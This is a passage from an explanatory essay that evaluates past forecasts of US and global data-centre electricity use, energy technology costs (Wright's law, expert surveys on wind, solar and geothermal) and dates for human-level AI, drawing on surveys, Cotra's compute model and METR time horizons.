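| Full-load power of a server with two processors | 365 watts until 2020 | 600 watts in 2023 |
| Electricity for servers with AI chips | No separate category | Under 2 TWh in 2017, over 40 TWh in 2023 |

An AI server typically holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs has a rated maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts, as much as 17 of the two-processor servers in the table. The 2016 report's projection did not account for these machines, and its successor gives the rise of AI as the main reason the projection was too low.

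But AI explains only part of the gap. With cooling and losses, AI servers accounted for roughly 55 TWh in 2023. That leaves about 120 TWh for everything else, so the projection would have been far too low even without AI servers. Conventional servers had doubled their use, from about 30 to nearly 60 TWh.

The 2016 projection underestimated growth, but it also started from too high a figure. It put data centres' electricity use in 2014 at 70 TWh, which Berkeley Lab now estimates was 58 TWh. One reason for the overestimate is that the model assumed the power draw of the largest servers would keep rising by 7% a year, as it had in data from before 2008. This gave 20 kilowatts per machine by 2020, twice what the most powerful ones actually drew. The two errors partly cancelled out for a while. The projection implies about 72 TWh for 2018, close to the later estimate of 76 TWh, even though use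 had grown by about 30% since 2014 instead of the projected 3%.

Only one alternative scenario for efficiency in 2016 was higher than the main projection, a hypothetical case in which efficiency had stopped improving in 2010. The others were lower, some by as much as 45%. No scenario had companies buying many more servers than expected, or servers that used much more power. A closing section on the years after 2020 included a warning that the flat demand might be "simply a plateau before an increase".

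An earlier Berkeley Lab report, from 2007, made the opposite mistake. It projected that the number of servers would keep growing as fast as it had since 2000, but growth slowed with the financial crisis. Both times, the forecasters assumed that the recent growth in server numbers would continue, just before it changed.

The 176 TWh figure also comes from a model, since nobody has meter readings for every data centre. Smith and colleagues have since revised it down slightly, mainly because companies had bought fewer GPUs than market researchers first reported. Their estimate for 2024 is 192 TWh, 14% more than in 2023. The revised figure for 2023 must therefore be about 168 TWh, which is still more than twice the old projection.

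### Projections for 2030

In 2024, Shehabi and colleagues expected American data centres to use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity. The June 2026 update gives 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues changed some of the inputs and reran the model to show which ones matter most.

| Assumption | US use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Main projection | 649 |
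| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 |
| 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 |
| AI servers that answer users work harder and draw more when idle | 782 |
| All the low values together | 521 |
| All the high values together | 843 |

The full range is 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity. The two extremes are unlikely because every uncertain input would have to be wrong in the same direction.

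Berkeley Lab also uses chip sales to estimate how much of this electricity is for AI. Companies shipped just over 7 million AI chips in 2024, and analysts expect 19 million in 2030. AI servers used a little under a quarter of data centres' electricity in 2023, and would use 55% in 2030, or 53% to 59% in the report's alternative scenarios. These shares exclude the electricity for cooling the AI servers.

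Joshi cites a hardware count of 7 to 12 gigawatts for AI systems in 2024, which comes to 61 to 105 TWh if they drew that much all year. The IEA's figures imply that all the world's data centres used about 415 TWh that year, so AI's share would have been 15% to 25%.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and that use by centres specialising in AI rose by 50%. Its central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA had forecast 945 TWh a year earlier, as PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reported. The 950 TWh projection is a third of Andrae and Edler's middle forecast, but the 3% share matches the bottom of their range.

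The IEA and Berkeley Lab projections do not fit together well. If both were right, American use would more than triple between 2024 and 2030, while use in the rest of the world would grow by only about a third. In 2025 the IEA expected the United States to use about 430 TWh in 2030, well below the low end of Berkeley Lab's range. Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy.

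### Inputs that come from experts

Changing the inputs for inference servers, which run finished AI models for users, moves Berkeley Lab's result the most, from 649 to 782 TWh. The average load and idle power of these servers are also among the inputs with the least data. On advice from an industry workshop and several specialists they questioned, Smith and colleagues cut the assumed load from 40% in the 2024 report to 20% by 2030, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many of them idle at other times. Several specialists agreed on this, but the team found no measurements to confirm it.

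Experts disagreed about how much power AI servers draw when idle. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory showed that an idle server drew about 18% of its rated maximum, and an engineer at a chip manufacturer supported a figure of 20%. Other specialists thought idle power could reach 50% of the maximum in commercial use, where operators keep servers ready so that users don't have to wait.

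Consider a server with a rated maximum of 10 kilowatts that draws 7 when working.

| Share of time working | Idle power | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 kW | 3.0 kW |
| 30% | 3 kW | 4.2 kW |
| 20% | 5 kW | 5.4 kW |

The first two rows use the percentages in the main projection and in the 782 TWh scenario. The third uses the 50% figure for idle power, which goes beyond the published scenarios and would raise the server's consumption by 80%. Like the percentages in the emissions forecasts, these come from experts, but here a reader can replace one and calculate the effect. Measurements from a few companies that meter their servers could show which percentages are right.

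Nobody can measure in advance how many chips companies will buy in 2030. Between successive editions of the market data that Berkeley Lab buys, analysts cut some forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. Over part of the same period, they raised their revenue forecasts because they expected customers to buy fewer but more powerful chips. A fall in the number of chips therefore does not necessarily mean lower electricity use. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead. Smith (2025), in the presentation *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, thought that orders and construction projects could support forecasts for three to four years, but called longer ones "much more speculative".

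Future efficiency and demand are also hard to judge. According to the IEA, the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating a video or having AI carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a text query, so total use depends on which tasks people give AI and how often.

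Berkeley Lab mostly avoids forecasting demand itself by starting from forecast chip sales, but the analysts who forecast those sales have to make their own assumptions about demand. The 2026 scenarios also leave out technological breakthroughs and shortages of grid power, but the IEA thinks that shortages of chips and energy equipment have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely. If data centres cannot connect to the grid in time, American use could be lower than the 521 TWh at the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range.

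## Costs of solar, wind and other energy technologies

Forecasts of energy costs are easier to judge than forecasts of data centres' electricity use. Between 2007 and 2016, researchers asked many experts about future costs, and some of the dates they forecast for have now passed. Several of the same technologies also have long cost records, so researchers can calculate what a simple formula would have predicted at the time.

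The usual measure of cost for power plants is the levelised cost of electricity, which is the total cost of building and running a plant divided by all the electricity it produces in its lifetime. Analysts give it in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh); $50 per MWh is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an aeroplane fell in a regular way as manufacturers built more of them, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) recounts. Wright's law relates the cost of a product to cumulative production, the total number ever made:

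cost = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

C₀ is the cost today, x₀ is cumulative production today, x is cumulative production at the forecast date, and b is a constant estimated from past data. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage saved per doubling is:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an exponent b of about 0.32. Suppose solar panels cost $100 each when manufacturers have made a million of them.

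| Cumulative production | Doublings | Cost of a panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | $100 |
| 2 million | 1 | $80 |
| 4 million | 2 | $64 |
| 8 million | 3 | $51 |

Three doublings reduce the cost by 49%, not 60%, because each 20% applies to a smaller amount than the one before.

Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips. In its general form, the cost falls by a fixed percentage r each year, however much anyone produces:

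cost = C₀ × (1 − r)^t

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast while production grows steadily. If cumulative production of solar panels grows by 26% a year, it doubles every three years, and a 20% learning rate lowers the cost by 7.2% a year. A forecaster using Moore's law could get the same 7.2% from past prices alone. The forecasts differ when growth changes. If growth slows to 8% a year, cumulative production takes nine years to double. A panel that cost $100 at the start of those nine years would then cost $80 according to Wright's law and $51 according to Moore's.

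Such disagreements have been uncommon in practice because successful technologies often grow steadily for decades. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two formulas were highly correlated. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on the records of 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

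### The test against costs in 2019

Experts in energy elicitations usually give percentiles of the future cost, such as a value they think the cost has only a 10% chance of falling below. Others state the probability that the cost will reach a given level. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues explain in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* that in most studies the experts are also told how much governments will spend on research. They add that experts may know of unpublished results. They also note that the cost of Brazilian sugarcane ethanol began to fall much faster after 1985, so extending the earlier trend would have produced a forecast that was too pessimistic.

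In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of forecast against observed costs. They collected 25 sets of expert forecasts from elicitations conducted between 2007 and 2016. Six technologies had both expert forecasts and observed costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysis cells, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water.

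For each technology, Meng and colleagues produced forecasts with four model-based methods, some using Wright's law and others Moore's law. They started the forecasts in various past years and compared both the forecasts and the experts' answers with the costs observed in 2019. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

The formulas' 90% ranges contained the observed 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to that cost for five of the six technologies. But both sets of medians were too high for five of the six, because costs fell faster than forecast.

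*How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that forecasters had underestimated cost reductions for offshore wind in the previous decade and overestimated them for nuclear power. The overestimate for nuclear power was probably the exception.

The two results in favour of the formulas are not equally strong evidence. A wide range contains the outcome more often than a narrow one with the same median, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030. This fits the overconfidence that Morgan reports in other fields. Narrow ranges cannot explain why the experts' medians also did worse, but six technologies are a very small sample. If experts and formulas were equally good and the six results were independent, one or the other would still do better in at least five of the six about 22% of the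 time. The results are also not independent, because the same changes in the energy sector affect several of the technologies at once.

According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers themselves warn against concluding that models are better in most cases. Their backgrounds give some assurance of balance, since Rupert Way works on cost formulas, while Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadón have run and defended expert elicitations.

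### Two surveys of wind experts

Ryan Wiser of Berkeley Lab led two large expert surveys on the cost of wind power, five years apart. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016) reports the first, and Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) summarises both. The experts estimated costs for turbines on land, turbines fixed to the seabed and floating turbines, so each expected fall in cost is given as a range across the three types.

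| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who answered | 163 | 140 |
| Response rate | 34% | 22% |
| Starting year | 2014 | 2019 |
| Starting cost | A default figure, which experts could change | Each expert's own estimate |
| Expected fall, median scenario | 24–30% by 2030 | 17–35% by 2035, 37–49% by 2050 |

Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36% and that of offshore wind by 28% to 49%. The experts had expected reductions of this size to take about 15 years. Costs also fell below the experts' low-cost estimate, an outcome they had given only a 10% chance.

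In 2020 the experts expected costs in 2050 to be about half of those predicted in the 2015 survey. The new forecasts were 43% lower for onshore wind, 54% lower for fixed offshore turbines and 45% lower for floating ones. The experts expected similar percentage reductions in both surveys, so the forecasts fell mainly because the starting costs were lower in 2020.

In an invented example, experts expect a cost of $100 to fall by 40%, to $60. Five years later the cost is $70, and they again expect a 40% fall, to $42. The new forecast is 30% lower than the old one, although the experts are no more optimistic about future progress than before. A modeller could get the same forecast without a second survey by applying the 40% from the first survey to the new cost.

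The default figure in the first survey may also have anchored the answers. In the 2020 survey, Wiser's team therefore required every expert to estimate the 2019 cost before forecasting future costs.

A learning curve would have predicted wind costs no better than the experts did over these five years. The cost of onshore wind had fallen by 10% to 20% per doubling of capacity in earlier decades, and the median expert's forecast in 2015 was consistent with that record. From 2014 to 2019, the cost actually fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. For offshore wind, the experts clearly did better than a learning curve would have. Costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would probably have predicted a further rise. The experts correctly expected costs to fall, but the fall was steeper than they expected.

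The experts were also right about an important cause of lower costs. In 2015 they named larger turbines as the main source of future savings, and expected the capacity of a typical new onshore turbine in North America to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030. By 2019 the American average was 2.5 megawatts, so 44% of the expected growth had happened in 31% of the time.

The survey team found no relationship between experts' accuracy and the type of organisation they worked for, so wind industry experts did not do noticeably worse than academics. The more accurate experts had given lower cost estimates and a larger gap between their median and low-cost figures. For onshore wind, experts on whole turbines or the market did better than specialists in single components. A small group the team had identified in advance as leading experts did better on offshore wind.

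### Why costs fell faster than forecast

Meng and colleagues think the likely reason was structural change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces. According to the wind surveys, many governments replaced fixed payments for wind power with auctions in which developers had to undercut one another. Turbines quickly got larger, offshore construction became a separate industry, and interest rates and steel prices were low. Wiser's team had told the experts to ignore interest rates and materials prices, so the experts should not be faulted for missing their effects, but correcting for both explains only a small part of the gap.

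This explanation is plausible for wind, and it shows a weakness of both methods. A formula fitted to earlier data cannot include the effect of a policy that no government has adopted yet. Experts could in principle have foreseen the auctions, but that would have required predicting politics more than engineering.

Experts' reluctance to give extreme answers may also have contributed. Ajay Gambhir, a researcher on energy and climate, told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost of solar systems fell by that much from 2010 to 2020, or 15% a year.

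They compare this with 2,905 projections from nine teams that run integrated assessment models, large computer models of the economy, energy and climate that inform the IPCC. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and no projection reached 6% a year. These were scenarios rather than predictions, but governments use them to judge what climate policy will cost.

Many of these models contain Wright's law, so the formula alone cannot explain such a large error. Modellers also add floor costs, below which they assume a technology's cost will never fall, and limits on how fast it can be built. Without limits, a model may install solar panels faster than factories could make them. But modellers choose the limits by judgement, so a model's forecast can still depend on someone's opinion of what is realistic. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the assumed floors.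 *The momentum of the solar energy transition* also attributes the error to outdated data and to some modellers not using learning curves at all.

### Technologies that are hard to mass-produce

Solar panels are modular, meaning factories make them in huge numbers as small, nearly identical units. A nuclear plant is less modular because it is a large project that builders adapt to its site. Meng and colleagues also forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies. The formulas gave lower costs than the experts for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones.

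The less modular technologies have generally not become cheaper. Way and colleagues note that the cost of nuclear power has risen, and that the cost of carbon capture has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. A formula fitted to such a record predicts little or no fall in cost, while experts may expect a new design to cut costs even though earlier ones did not. Experts have overestimated nuclear savings in the past, which favours the formulas, although the forecasts for 2030 cannot be checked yet. Because experts' errors do not all go in one direction, lowering all their cost estimates to correct for the solar and wind results would make the nuclear forecasts worse.

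*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) estimates that the cost of geothermal power, which uses underground heat, has risen by 20% with each doubling of capacity, a learning rate of −20%. At that rate, three doublings would raise a cost of $100 to $173. The estimate is based on data from all 514 plants built over seven decades, with costs for 206 of them. The 90% range for the learning rate is wide, from −41% to −3%, but every value in it means rising costs.

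The IEA's 2024 report on geothermal power used expert elicitation and projected cost reductions of up to 80% by 2035. Even if capacity doubled three times by then, costs would have to fall by 42% per doubling to reach 80%. Capacity has grown slowly so far, with only 0.2 gigawatts added in 2024.

Mueller and colleagues interviewed 51 people in the field to find out why costs had risen. Developers had used the hottest and most accessible sites first. Rock and regulations differ from place to place, so each project needs its own design, and much of the skill stays with local drilling crews. In the United States, though, costs fell by 18% per doubling, so a world average can hide progress within a country.

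The experts behind the IEA's figure may be right to expect a change, because they were partly judging newer methods that depend less on natural underground water. Mueller and colleagues accept that these methods could improve faster in suitable places, but think a rapid worldwide fall in cost is unlikely. To reach that view, they asked 11 experts to rate the complexity of each technology's projects and the need to customise them, rather than asking them to estimate costs. Researchers have linked both characteristics to slow learning in other technologies. Engineers may know how much redesign each new site requires even if they cannot say what a plant will cost in 2035. An earlier study tested this rating-based approach on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, and found that 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

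### Wright's law to 2050

Way and colleagues used a version of Wright's law that includes random shocks to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. The larger the past shocks, the wider the forecast range. They also calculated the cost of the world's energy system in three scenarios. Replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping them, even without counting the damage from climate change.

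Way and colleagues give a 95% range of roughly $2 to $40 per MWh for solar power in 2050 after a fast transition, a twentyfold spread. This range represents the uncertainty more honestly than a narrow one would, but it gives an investor in a single solar project little guidance. It is more useful for comparing whole energy systems, because inflation-adjusted fossil fuel prices have shown no long-run fall in 140 years.

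Forecasting cost with Wright's law requires a forecast of production. In the panel example, the forecast cost was $80 with one doubling of production and $51 with three. Production in 2050 depends on prices, politics and habits, as adoption shares do. Way and colleagues therefore estimate costs for each scenario without claiming to know which will happen.

Critics also point out that costs may stop following the curves. Gambhir told Quartz there could be floors that prices "smash into on their way down", and a jump in the price of polysilicon, the main material in solar cells, pushed solar prices up in early 2021. Learning rates are also uncertain. Solar output has grown by 44% a year for 30 years while costs fell by about 10% a year, which implies a learning rate of around 18%, but Mueller and colleagues cite an estimate of 34%. After three doublings, costs would be 55% of their original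 level at the first rate and 29% at the second.

*The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows for electrolysers that the choice of which capacity to count can matter as much as the learning rate. Suppose the world has 10 gigawatts of alkaline electrolysers and 1 gigawatt of PEM ones, and builders add 9 gigawatts of PEM. If PEM makers learn only from PEM electrolysers, the relevant capacity has risen tenfold, and a 20% learning rate cuts the cost by 52%. If they learn equally from both types, the relevant capacity has risen only from 11 to 20 gigawatts, and the same rate cuts the cost by 18%.

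In reply, Way and colleagues point to tests on past data. Researchers forecast the costs of 50 technologies up to 20 years ahead from successive past dates, using only the cost data available at each date. Across about 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Way and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their own four technologies, and most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers, which have a short and erratic record, were less accurate, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for the larger errors.

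This is much better evidence than anyone has for the experts' percentages, and it answers the claim that the curves are merely lines through a few success stories. It does not fully answer the objection about production, because the test on the four energy technologies used actual later production figures, which no forecaster would have had. Moore's law needs no such figures and has been about as accurate in past tests, so knowing them was probably only a modest advantage while growth was steady. It would matter more if growth slowed sharply before 2050.

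The 6,000 forecasts also overlap heavily, because those made for one technology in neighbouring years share most of their data. The method works only for technologies that are already improving, and Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Solar power has a record going back to 1958, but for a new technology somebody has to judge whether its costs will fall or stay roughly constant.

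### Costs in 2025 and 2026

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) publishes world average costs each year. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) gives $44 per MWh for new solar plants, $33 for onshore wind and $78 for offshore wind.

Solar costs have stopped falling for the moment. The average cost rose by 0.6% in 2024 and, according to IRENA, did not change in 2025. Developers installed about 450 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. Even if these additions raised the world's total capacity by only half, a 20% learning rate would imply a 12% fall in costs over the two years.

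IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports that the cost of installing solar fell by more than 10% in 2024. Financing costs, the amount of sun at new sites and a shift between markets offset this saving. The price of solar electricity can therefore stay flat while equipment costs follow a learning curve, so forecasting that price requires more than the curve. Two years of flat prices are also well within the random variation that Way and colleagues allow for.

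In 2013, Nagy and colleagues published a forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. If the cost fell by the same percentage each year between those dates, it would be about 3.5 cents in 2025. The actual cost was 4.4 cents, and inflation since 2013 could explain most of the difference. This is a good result for a simple formula over 12 years, and far closer than the integrated assessment models came over a shorter period.

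The installed cost of large four-hour battery storage systems fell by nearly 30% in 2025, to about $140 per kilowatt-hour. It has fallen by 95% since 2010, an average of 18% a year, which is faster than the long-run rate of about 10% a year that Way and colleagues describe for batteries.

The 2020 wind survey is harder to check in the same way. China built about three-quarters of the world's new wind capacity in 2025 and strongly influences the world average cost, but 85 of the 97 experts who answered on onshore wind gave estimates for Europe or North America. A fair comparison would use regional costs, and the first date the experts were asked about was 2025.

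IRENA expects higher commodity prices and trade barriers to raise installation costs in the near term, including in 2026. It expects costs to fall again by 2035, but more slowly than in the past. Solar electricity would have to become 55% cheaper in five years to reach 2 cents by 2030, or about a third cheaper if the 2-cent figure is adjusted for inflation to roughly 3 cents.

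## Dates for human-level AI

Solar costs can be measured in dollars per megawatt-hour, but there is no agreed unit for how close AI is to human ability. Early forecasters therefore asked researchers to judge the distance or name a date. Others based their forecasts on computing power or on the length of the tasks that AI can finish. Most of the forecast dates are still in the future, but those of some shorter-range forecasts have now arrived.

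### Hanson's interviews

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson guessed in 2012 that AI had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, limited the guess to the areas of AI that use probability. Over the next five years, he asked researchers at conferences and workshops how far their own subfields had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Most of those who gave a percentage said 10% or less.

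At a constant pace, the time needed for the whole distance is:

total years = years observed / fraction covered

If 10% took 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.10 = 200 years. If 5% took 20 years, it takes 400. Twenty of those years have passed, which leaves 180 to 380. Hanson concluded that there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

| Subfield | Researcher | Covered in 20 years | Whole distance at that pace |
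|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Past human level before the 20 years began | – |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 100 years |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 200 years |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 400 years |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Over 2,000 years |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Over 4,000 years |

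To get one date from such different answers, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, counted about 15 people in Hanson's sample and calculated a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. An answer of 5% given in 2012 leads to the same date. The median subfield is the wrong one to use if a broadly capable AI needs only a few subfields. Nor could anyone have estimated progress in an essential subfield if it does not exist yet.

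The assumption of a constant pace matters even more. Suppose a field covers twice as much of the distance in each 20-year period as in the one before. If it covered 5% between 1992 and 2012, it would cover another 10% by 2032, another 20% by 2052 and another 40% by 2072.

| Covered 1992–2012 | Arrival at a constant pace | Arrival if the pace doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2392 | 2080 |
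| 10% | 2192 | 2061 |
| 20% | 2092 | 2044 |

Hanson asked whether progress was speeding up. Of the nine people whose answers AI Impacts could use, four thought it was, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing down. In a larger 2016 survey, 67% of machine learning researchers said progress was speeding up. That survey also asked how much of the distance to human-level performance their subfield had covered since they joined it, and the answers implied a median of only 36 years from 2020 to cover the rest.

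Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years until human-level AI, compared with 142 for those with at least 20 years, though there were only eight of them. Accelerating progress would produce this pattern, because veterans average the recent gains with slower early decades. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen.

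The other weakness of the interview percentages is that they depend on where the scale ends. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around its successes. This was a sensible precaution, but it didn't tell them how much work remained, and they needed to know that to estimate the fraction already done. Hanson later told TheBlaze that human-level AI would probably not arrive until 2150. He also said that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain", which is a good reason to distrust the interviews too.

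Among the subfields, the assumption of a constant pace has done worst in language. At the pace Cardie estimated, language would now be about a third of the way to human ability. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers evaluated AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. By the third quarter of 2025, models produced work of at least minimally sufficient quality more than 70% of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Even by that minimal standard, a field a third of the way to human ability should not be doing that well.

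### Surveys of thousands of researchers

AI Impacts has also asked researchers for dates directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave machines a 10% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues undisrupted.

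The date barely changed between the first two rounds. In 2016, 352 respondents gave 2061. The next round had 738 respondents, and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported its date as 2059, though the later paper gives 2060. Over the following year, in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years closer.

Not all the researchers who answered in 2023 had answered in 2022, but individuals change their minds by similar amounts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Since answers can shift 14 years later or 13 years earlier, recent news probably influences them at least as much as any settled view of the problem.

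The surveys contain a larger inconsistency. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet in 2023 respondents gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence. In 2022 the gap was more than a century.

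*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date, 2116, to the time businesses need to put the technology to use. Respondents may well have been thinking of that, but the definition covers only what machines could do. The word "occupation" perhaps made them think of judges, priests and nurses, and of why people might want a human in those jobs. Whatever the cause, a forecaster can report either 2047 or 2116 as the experts' view of when AI will be able to do all human work.

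AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways. In the fixed-probability wording, respondents give the years by which the chance of human-level AI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year wording, they give the chance that it will arrive within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. People have tended to give later dates in the fixed-year version, though someone with a clear view should give the same forecast either way. This may be because an answer like "10% within 20 years" feels cautious, while the fixed-probability wording requires people to name a year for a 50% chance. AI Impacts therefore gives some people one wording and some the other, and combines the results.

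Analysts must make further choices to turn the answers into a single date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. Suppose five researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 95%, 90%, 40%, 15% and 10%. An analyst who takes the mean would report a 50% chance by 2047, while one who takes the median would report 40%. Three of the five researchers think it will probably not happen by then.

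### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Survey forecasts about 2047 can't be checked for decades, so the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect forecasts that would come due sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. In one round, LEAP (2025) compared 277 experts with 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, generalists who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

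The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, about seven times the level when the forecasts were made, and to assist in 18% of US work hours, about four times the level then.

LEAP's broadest question described three versions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match. Summaries presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, and critics objected that a predicted share of the panel is not the same as a probability.

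A panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" may think there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid. Or the panellist may be certain that progress will be borderline and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid, in which case the chance of unmistakably rapid progress is zero. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed considerable progress, so a panellist who expected less had no suitable option. LEAP's questions about benchmark scores and revenue avoid both problems because nobody has to interpret the outcome.

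### Cotra's forecast from computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to replace opinions about dates with a resource model. Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, forecasts when AI will have effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. This is not quite the same as forecasting human-level AI. The calculation has four steps.

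1. Estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Biology provides reference points. If a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a person of about 30 has done roughly 10²⁴. Cotra put the total for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at around 10⁴¹. Estimates for training a neural network of about the brain's size fall in between.
2. Give each estimate a weight, to get a probability distribution for the requirement.
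3. Reduce the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Project how much computing a developer could afford, from the falling price of hardware and growing budgets. The forecast date is when this reaches the requirement.

Cotra's median estimate was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because an easier target, AI that could automate much of AI research, now seemed sufficient.

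In a simplified version of this method, the forecast date is much more sensitive to errors in the growth rates than to proportionally similar errors in the computing requirement. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, hardware prices halve just as fast, and budgets double every two years, what a developer can achieve grows tenfold about every 2.6 years. At that rate, if the requirement is ten billion times what is affordable today, the wait is 26 years. If that estimate is a thousand times too low, the wait grows by only about eight years. But if algorithms halve the requirement every year and a half, the wait shrinks from 26 years to 21.

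Hardware prices have a long record, but Cotra had no such record for weighting the biological estimates and chose the weights by judgement. In 2020 there was also little evidence on how fast algorithms would improve at tasks no system could do yet, or on how much companies would spend. Cotra's forecast therefore still relied on one expert's numbers, but other people could dispute each number separately, which they cannot do when a survey respondent gives only a year, such as 2047.

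Hanson's estimate of centuries also fits poorly with this accounting. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about tenfold every 7.7 years, so it grew roughly 400-fold during the 20 years that researchers were judging. If it kept growing at that rate until 2392, the budget that paid for about 10²³ calculations to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020 would pay for about 10⁷¹. That is 10³⁰ times Cotra's figure for all of evolution. Physical limits would stop the growth long before then, but even a small part of it would probably be enough if computing power is what AI lacks. Someone who thinks AI lacks ideas instead could still defend a long wait, but not by assuming that the last 20 years will repeat.

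### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress in human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI systems. They fit a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

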